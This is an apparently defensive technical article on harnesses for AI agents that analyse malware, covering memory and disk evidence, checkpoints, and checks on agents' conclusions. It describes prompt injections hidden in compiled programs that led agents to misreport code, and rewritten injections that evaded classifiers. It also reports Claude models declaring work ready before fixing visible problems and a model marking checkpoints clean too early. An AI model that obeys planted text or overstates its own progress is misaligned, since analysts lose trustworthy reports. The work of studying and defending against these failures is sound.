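A forensic investigator may object that disposal destroys evidence, and the objection is strongest for malware that exists only in memory. Stoyanov (2026) writes that modern attacks increasingly use such malware together with encrypted traffic, which leaves too little evidence for traditional methods to analyse after an incident. A laboratory that destroyed its detonation machine and kept only the network capture might have only packets it could not read.

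The harness should first pause the machine, which stops the sample without erasing its memory. It should then save the evidence that would disappear soonest:

1. The machine's memory, which may contain the unpacked program, encryption keys and details of open connections.
2. The changes to its disk since the clean snapshot, including any records that haven't yet left the machine.
3. The network capture and the harness's log, which are already outside and need only a final hash.
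4. The sample's hash, the snapshot's identifier and the settings, so that someone can repeat the run.

Cloud providers give similar advice for hacked containers. AWS's *Incident response and forensics* includes steps to pause the container and snapshot its storage before replacing and deleting the container. Google Cloud's *Mitigate security incidents* starts with a disk snapshot and notes that redeploying a container ends its running processes. A disk snapshot alone would miss malware that exists only in memory.

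A checkpoint can save a container's processes and their memory. *KEP-2008*, a design document for the container management system Kubernetes, describes copying a running container without stopping it or letting it detect the copy. An investigator can then restore the copy in a separate sandbox. CRIU, the tool behind this feature, also saves open files and network sockets. The copy needs the same precautions as the original sample, because restoring it lets the malware resume from the moment it was copied.

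Keeping all the evidence forever would be expensive. With 2 gigabytes of memory per machine, as in the 2021 study of evasive malware, 10,000 detonations would produce about 20 terabytes of memory dumps before compression. A laboratory could delete the dumps automatically after a few days unless the run was unusual, for example because a recorder stopped or the sample behaved differently from before. As long as the sample still works, the laboratory can reproduce much of the evidence by running it again. It may not be able to reproduce a control server's replies or the agent's session, so it should keep those.

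### Resuming a long analysis

Restoring the original image after every accident could discard hours of valid analysis. The agent can return to a later checkpoint instead, but only if that checkpoint is complete and clean.

A checkpoint's completeness depends mainly on timing. Dong and colleagues explain that restoring files without the processes that use them leaves those processes running with in-memory data about files that no longer exist. Guo and colleagues' Planarian avoids this by waiting for running commands to finish, freezing the sandbox, and then saving its processes and files together with its position in the list of requests to remote services. If any part fails, Planarian treats the checkpoint as invalid. To restore a checkpoint, it first reverses later changes to remote services, such as database edits, and then restores the files and processes.

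Checkpoints can add little overhead because most of the state stays the same between steps. In Dong and colleagues' measurements on coding tasks, a typical step changed about 12% of the process memory and 0.005% of the files. Their system saves only the changes and restores an earlier state in about 2 milliseconds on average. In Guo and colleagues' tests on system and database administration, managing checkpoints increased completion time by 1% to 3%.

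For malware analysis, restoring the processes may be a mistake. If a malformed sample has taken over the decompiler, a checkpoint of the running decompiler preserves the attack. Saving only the files and restarting every tool is safer. This also avoids the mismatch that Dong and colleagues describe, since no old process survives, and the only delay is the time needed to reopen the database. The files can still carry an attack, so the checkpoint needs checking too.

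No test can prove that a checkpoint is clean, but a builder can make it likely. The harness should save a checkpoint before each risky step, such as running an unfamiliar unpacker, and label it with what the agent has done so far. Before using a checkpoint, the harness can compare the hashes of the sample and the tools with the originals from outside the container, and run the main tools on a harmless file with a known answer. It should keep several checkpoints, because unnoticed damage may predate the newest one.

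Suppose an agent has worked for three hours, with a checkpoint every hour, when a hash check finds an altered library. The library is intact in the second checkpoint but not in the third. The harness keeps the damaged container for investigation and restores the second checkpoint in a new container. It then starts a new model session with the notes from the first two hours and an explanation of what went wrong. The notes from the third hour remain in the evidence store, but the agent should treat them as leads and rerun the commands behind them, because some of those commands may have used the altered library.

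## Catching wrong conclusions that a fresh container does not prevent

A clean checkpoint gives the agent intact tools, but it doesn't change the sample. For example, a malware author may put the words "backup utility, no network functions" among a program's strings, and the agent may believe them. The sample in the next container will still contain those words. If the harness also copies in the agent's notes or keeps the old model context, the agent may start the new session with the same false belief.

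A fresh container also leaves the model unchanged. Nishizaka, Fujiwara and colleagues (2026) tested three agents on 24 reverse-engineering challenges and traced their failures to four weaknesses, which they call training bias, over-trust in observations, context limitation and plan persistence. A new session may help with the last two because it starts with an empty context and no plan. It does not change the model's training or its tendency to trust tool output, so two clean runs can reach the same wrong conclusion for the same reason.

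### Text written to mislead the agent

In *Automatically Attacking Software Reverse Engineering AI Agents*, Crawford, Phillips and McClure (2026) hid instructions for an AI model in small C programs. They stored the text in variables that the programs didn't need, so the programs worked as before. The text survived compilation and appeared in Ghidra's output, where it led an agent to misreport what the program does.

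The researchers found effective wording with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the most successful candidates. Each candidate had to work in the middle of a full analysis session, so the search included the agent program's instructions and list of tools. Ideally, the attacker runs the search on the model that the victim uses. A malware author may not know which model a laboratory has chosen, but popular combinations of model and agent program are easy to guess. The paper demonstrates the attack on only a few short programs, so it shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would work on real malware.

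In a follow-up, *Investigating Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks Against Software Reverse Engineering* (2026), Crawford and McClure tested two defences on 20 such programs: a filter that looks for suspicious text patterns and a neural network that classifies text as an attack or not. *When Binaries Talk Back* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reports that the researchers detected the attack in all 20 programs when checking the list of strings, but in only 15 of 24 affected functions when checking the decompiled code. Rewritten attacks evaded the neural network in 13 of 20 cases. The agent used Qwen3-8B, a small model, so stronger models may respond differently to the same text.

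A filter is therefore useful for alerting the analyst but not for keeping forged messages out. The harness should report a match instead of silently deleting the text, because a forged message to an AI system is evidence about the program's author. Such messages already occur outside laboratories. Besides the Gaslight backdoor, Santos-Grueiro cites a malware prototype that Check Point found in 2025, and malicious software packages found in 2026 with headers that never run and seem designed to confuse AI analysis.

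### One string that looks like three pieces of evidence

Text in a program can mislead an agent without containing an instruction. A program may include the string `credential_dump_enabled` but have no code for stealing credentials. A string extractor lists it, the decompiler shows it as a constant, and a summary of the program's capabilities repeats it. All three outputs are accurate, but an agent may take them as three independent signs that the program steals credentials.

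Suppose a certain kind of finding is wrong 20% of the time. Three independent findings would all be wrong 0.8% of the time (0.2³ = 0.008), but three copies of one finding would all be wrong 20% of the time.

Santos-Grueiro measured both kinds of mistake with harmless Linux programs. Each program had a clean version and a version with misleading content, and both versions passed the same behaviour checks. The main experiment tested 20 programs with two models, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, for a total of 40 cases.

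In the first test, the misleading content called for an unsafe action. When the sample's text was mixed into the rest of the prompt, the models proposed that action in 35 of the 40 cases, compared with none for the clean versions. Labelling the text as data and keeping it apart from the analyst's instructions reduced this to 15. A program outside the model then checked each proposal against a list of permitted tools, their allowed arguments and what the analyst had authorised. It refused all 15 and allowed all 40 matching requests from the analyst. But only 8 of those 40 runs completed their task, so correct permissions don't guarantee a useful analysis.

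This check works because the model has no command line and can propose only fixed operations. That restriction would have stopped the agent in the Chrome installer analysis from writing its own parser for the Gentee archive. A laboratory that wants its agent to improvise like this has to rely on the sandbox to contain unsafe commands, as REMnux does, and set strict permissions for actions that affect anything outside it, such as uploading a file or changing a shared database.

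The 35 out of 40 result shouldn't be taken as a general success rate for these attacks. In an earlier experiment with four models and 11,520 calls, the unprotected models accepted the planted claim in only 7.9% of the relevant responses, and the difference from the clean versions could have been chance. In a later one, the text reached the model in all 32 sessions, but neither model proposed the action. The effect evidently depends on how the harness presents the text. However, the overall totals stayed the same when Santos-Grueiro repeated the calls for four of the 20 programs.

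The second test compared two rules for accepting a claim. Both required enough evidence of a suitable kind, but the first counted every record separately, while the second counted records from the same origin as one. On identical draft reports, the first rule accepted a false claim in 23 of 40 cases and the second in none. Both rules accepted all 40 properly supported claims.

Santos-Grueiro then used real output from Ghidra, angr and r2pipe (an interface for controlling Radare2) on 16 more programs. Separate counting never accepted the false claim when a draft used only one tool, but accepted it in all 32 cases when a draft combined all three, because the additional tools made the claim look better supported.

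Going back to a single tool can lose true findings. Tests using only Ghidra accepted all 16 properly supported claims, but those using only r2pipe accepted 9 and those using only angr accepted 5. Grouping records by origin kept all 32 supported claims in the combined drafts and rejected all 32 false ones. Grouping by exact location alone still accepted half of the false claims, because rejecting them required the harness to know that records from different places in the program came from a common source.

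The harness can group evidence this way only if it records where in the sample each piece of output came from and how one record led to another. It can't reconstruct these links from the agent's prose. The harness must also control the final report, because in all 32 cases a free-text field repeated the false claim after the rule had rejected it. Santos-Grueiro fixed this by having an ordinary program write the report using only the checked claims.

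The experiments used invented programs and short, fixed tasks. They also barely tested the rule for stored notes, because neither model tried to mark an old hypothesis as confirmed without new evidence.

### fast16, where the evidence keeps changing

Real malware can mislead an agent without containing any text addressed to it. SentinelLABS built a benchmark from fast16, a 2005 Windows toolkit that sabotages engineering software by changing its code. Red Sky Alliance's *Beyond Vulnerability Discovery*, a repost of the SentinelLABS report, explains why fast16 is hard to analyse. One of its components is a driver that looks like a rootkit (malware that hides deep inside the operating system) but actually contains 101 rules for finding and replacing code in other programs.

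SentinelLABS first gave the fast16 file to five models from different companies, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. At best, they concluded that it was a rootkit and got no further. Most human analysts had made the same mistake at first. A vote among the five would have confirmed the wrong answer, even if each had run in a new container.

For the benchmark, each model worked with the disassembler IDA Pro in a sandbox with no network. The model had to produce an annotated database of the program and tie each claim to a specific address so that others could check it. It received new material in eight stages.

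| Stage | New material | What the model had to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The fast16 program | Find its hidden components, annotate them and report on them |
| 2 | An installer for LS-DYNA, a simulation program | Work out whether and how fast16 would change it |
| 3 | More versions of LS-DYNA | Recognise that most are not effective targets |
| 4 | Two other programs, PKPM and MOHID | Recognise that neither is a suitable target |
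| 5 | Parts of the simulation program ANSYS AUTODYN | Test a claim by the security company Symantec that an unavailable version was the target |
| 6 | Published reports on fast16 | Compare each outside claim with the evidence |
| 7 | Examples of good threat reports | Write a report of publishable quality |
| 8 | More parts of AUTODYN | Revise earlier conclusions without overcorrecting |

All three runs of GPT-5.6 Sol finished. GPT-5.5 worked for a day or two at a time but never completed the first stage, because defects remained in its databases. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 got further, but repeatedly declared work ready before fixing visible problems. The only run of GLM-5.2 lost 113 functions from its database and had to restore them from a backup. *ИИ сначала поверил в свою версию, а потом сам себя разоблачил* (Antipov, 2026) reported these results on 23 July, when GPT-5.6 Sol was the only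 model to have finished. SentinelOne, the company behind SentinelLABS, says in *AI vs AI* (2026), a notice for a September webinar, that two of six model families had finished, but it does not name the second.

GPT-5.6 Sol made serious mistakes as well. In one run, it found that some of fast16's rules also matched code in MOHID and PKPM, and suggested that fast16 might be a harmless compatibility tool. The matches were real, but when the model later checked whether they added up to a meaningful series of changes, it found that they did so only in LS-DYNA. In the other two programs, the rules had matched scattered fragments, often generic code that a compiler had inserted. The model kept the measurements but marked the theory as rejected so that later work wouldn't rely on it.

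Red Sky Alliance attributes the completed runs to this kind of correction. All the models found and fixed individual errors, but those that finished also traced what depended on each error and repaired the files that later stages would use. In the earlier database example, the agent has to recheck `encrypt_all_files`, the main function and the verdict of ransomware as well as rename `encrypt_file`.

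Automated checks didn't remove the need for people. The webinar notice mentions an automated verification suite that reported "no failures" on a wrong conclusion. GPT-5.6 Sol also marked some checkpoints as clean before later reviews found problems in them. Throughout the runs, people decided when to release evidence, pointed out blind spots and judged the quality of the work, so the results don't show what the model could do alone. The results also rest on one malware case and only a few runs per model. SentinelLABS had already published its analysis of fast16, so future models may have the answer in their training data.

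### What each check can catch

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A second agent with another tool | Errors in one tool's output, careless readings | Misleading content that every tool extracts correctly, errors the models share |
| A supervisor that keeps the shared record | Contradictions between agents, lost or unfinished work | False entries that no agent disputes |
| A repeat from the original sample in a new container | Altered tools, patched samples, wrong names and notes | Misleading content in the sample, a wrong reading of correct output |
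| An oracle | Wrong answers to the question it tests | Every other question, and how the agent got the answer |

SentinelOne's *Building an Adversarial Consensus Engine* describes a system that analyses Mac malware using the first two checks together. Four agents examine the same file in turn, using Radare2, Ghidra, Binary Ninja and IDA Pro. Each receives the findings so far, must verify or reject them, and can add its own. In a second round, the agents review one another's claims in a different order. A separate agent then writes the report from the surviving claims, citing an address in the program for each.

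The system caught several errors. Radare2 had turned `/api/req/res`, part of a control server's address, into `/api/req_res`, but the Ghidra agent read the correct text directly from the program's data. A defender searching for the wrong version would have found nothing. In another sample, the reviewers rejected a supposed address on the anonymous Tor network that was really standard text from the Go programming language. They also rejected a "download" command that existed only in Binary Ninja's output.

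All of these were errors in reading the file, which comparing tools is a good way to find. The false claims Santos-Grueiro describes arose even though every tool read the file correctly. Four agents could all confirm that `credential_dump_enabled` is in the program, but their agreement would not be evidence that the program steals passwords. A reviewer should therefore have to cite evidence from a different origin, such as the code that would read the passwords.

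The agents aren't fully independent in other ways. They all run on Claude models, so they may share a blind spot, and each sees the earlier agents' claims before making its own judgement. In one test, only Ghidra's agent found some scrambled strings, and the others confirmed them after someone asked whether the finding was right. The finding may well be correct, but confirming it when asked is weaker evidence than finding the strings separately. Hidden instructions can also spread from one agent to another. Santos-Grueiro cites an experiment with GPT-4o, an older model, in which hidden instructions caused code to run in 2% to 4% of attempts against single agents but 72% to 80% against a multi-agent system.

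The supervisor in this system, called the Orchestrator, passes the shared record from one agent to the next. It keeps separate lists of verified, disputed and rejected claims, which helps keep rejected claims from being reintroduced. When a timeout killed the agent writing the report, the Orchestrator still had the findings and could start another agent, but only after a person told it the report was missing. The record exists only in the model's context, and SentinelOne notes that compaction becomes a problem with smaller models, so the harness should save each version of the record in the evidence store.

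A supervisor can also receive bad information from the harness. At first, SentinelOne's scripts printed "Analysis complete" even when a tool had failed, so agents tried to interpret empty files and produced nonsense. The scripts now stop with an error. SentinelOne describes individual successes but gives no overall error rate, so it isn't clear how many wrong claims still get through.

Repeating an observation in a new container deals with the damage described in the two previous sections. The harness runs the same command on the original sample with clean tools and none of the agent's notes. If a wrong function name or an altered library caused the finding, the repeat should give a different result. Where possible, the repeat shouldn't involve a model, since a script that decodes a string will not be influenced by the string's content.

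If the question needs a model's judgement, a new session should not be given the first conclusion. *AI-Assisted Malware Analysis Tips*, a cheat sheet on Zeltser's website, recommends hiding earlier reports and describing the sample in neutral terms, because an agent may adopt a verdict implied by the question. For example, "What does this function do?" is better than "How does this function steal passwords?" Using a model from another company may reduce shared errors, but the first fast16 trials included models from five companies.

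Where an oracle exists, it is the clearest way to check a conclusion. For example, if an agent claims to have decoded a sample's messages, it can write a decoder for the harness to test on recorded traffic that the agent hasn't seen. CrackMeBench and SRE-Bench use oracles of this kind. The test data has to be new because a script could otherwise just print the answer, as Quarkslab's scripts did.

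Larger claims can be tested too. Help Net Security's *AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack* (2026) describes how the security company Intezer used agents to rebuild the source code of TinyTurla-NG, a backdoor. The rebuilt program had 1,072 functions, and a comparison tool matched 1,034 of the original's 1,041. Intezer notes that this measures only the program's structure, so it separately compared what the functions in each pair do. Even a perfect copy wouldn't reveal who wrote the malware or what they wanted, and there is rarely a reliable way to check conclusions about either.

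### Accepting one finding

These checks take too long to apply to every line of a report. Help Net Security's *A single malware file can outweigh an entire AI dataset* (2026) says that a trained analyst can take hours to weeks to confirm a malware verdict. The full procedure makes most sense for findings that someone will act on, for instance by blocking an address or naming a malware family. An agent's report that a sample downloads a second program from a certain server would qualify if someone planned to block that server.

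1. **Sample hash.** The harness calculates the SHA-256 hash of the read-only original and compares it with the hash in the finding. If the finding concerns an unpacked file, the record needs both hashes and the command that produced one file from the other.
2. **Command.** The analyst takes the exact command from the harness's log, since the agent's account of it may be wrong. If there is no such command, the finding goes back to the agent as an untested idea.
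3. **Tool version.** The record includes the tool's version and the digest of the image.
4. **Recorded output.** The analyst reads the raw output and the exit code, and checks that the server's address came from the sample and not from the tool's own help text. The record states whether the output shows only a string, code that could download a file, or an actual attempt to do so. It also gives the location in the sample, so that nobody counts the same string twice.
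5. **Independent repeat.** The harness runs the command again in a new container, on the original sample and without the agent's notes. A second method then tests the claim from a different origin. Here, that could be a detonation with a simulated server, recorded outside the machine. If the sample makes no request, the claim isn't necessarily false.
6. **Human decision.** A named analyst accepts the finding, rejects it or keeps it as a hypothesis, and writes down why. An analyst might accept that the sample contains code for the download but leave open whether it ever runs.

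The last step, the analyst's review, is less reliable than it looks. Help Net Security cites a study in which security professionals using generative AI did no better than beginners without it, and had difficulty catching the AI's mistakes. Other research found that teaching people about their tendency to trust automated systems doesn't remove that tendency. The analyst should therefore see the raw output first, and write down what it shows before reading the agent's explanation and verdict.

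Each accepted finding should also list the earlier findings it relies on. If the finding about the download later proves wrong, the analyst can withdraw it and reopen everything that depended on it, including any rule that already blocks the server.
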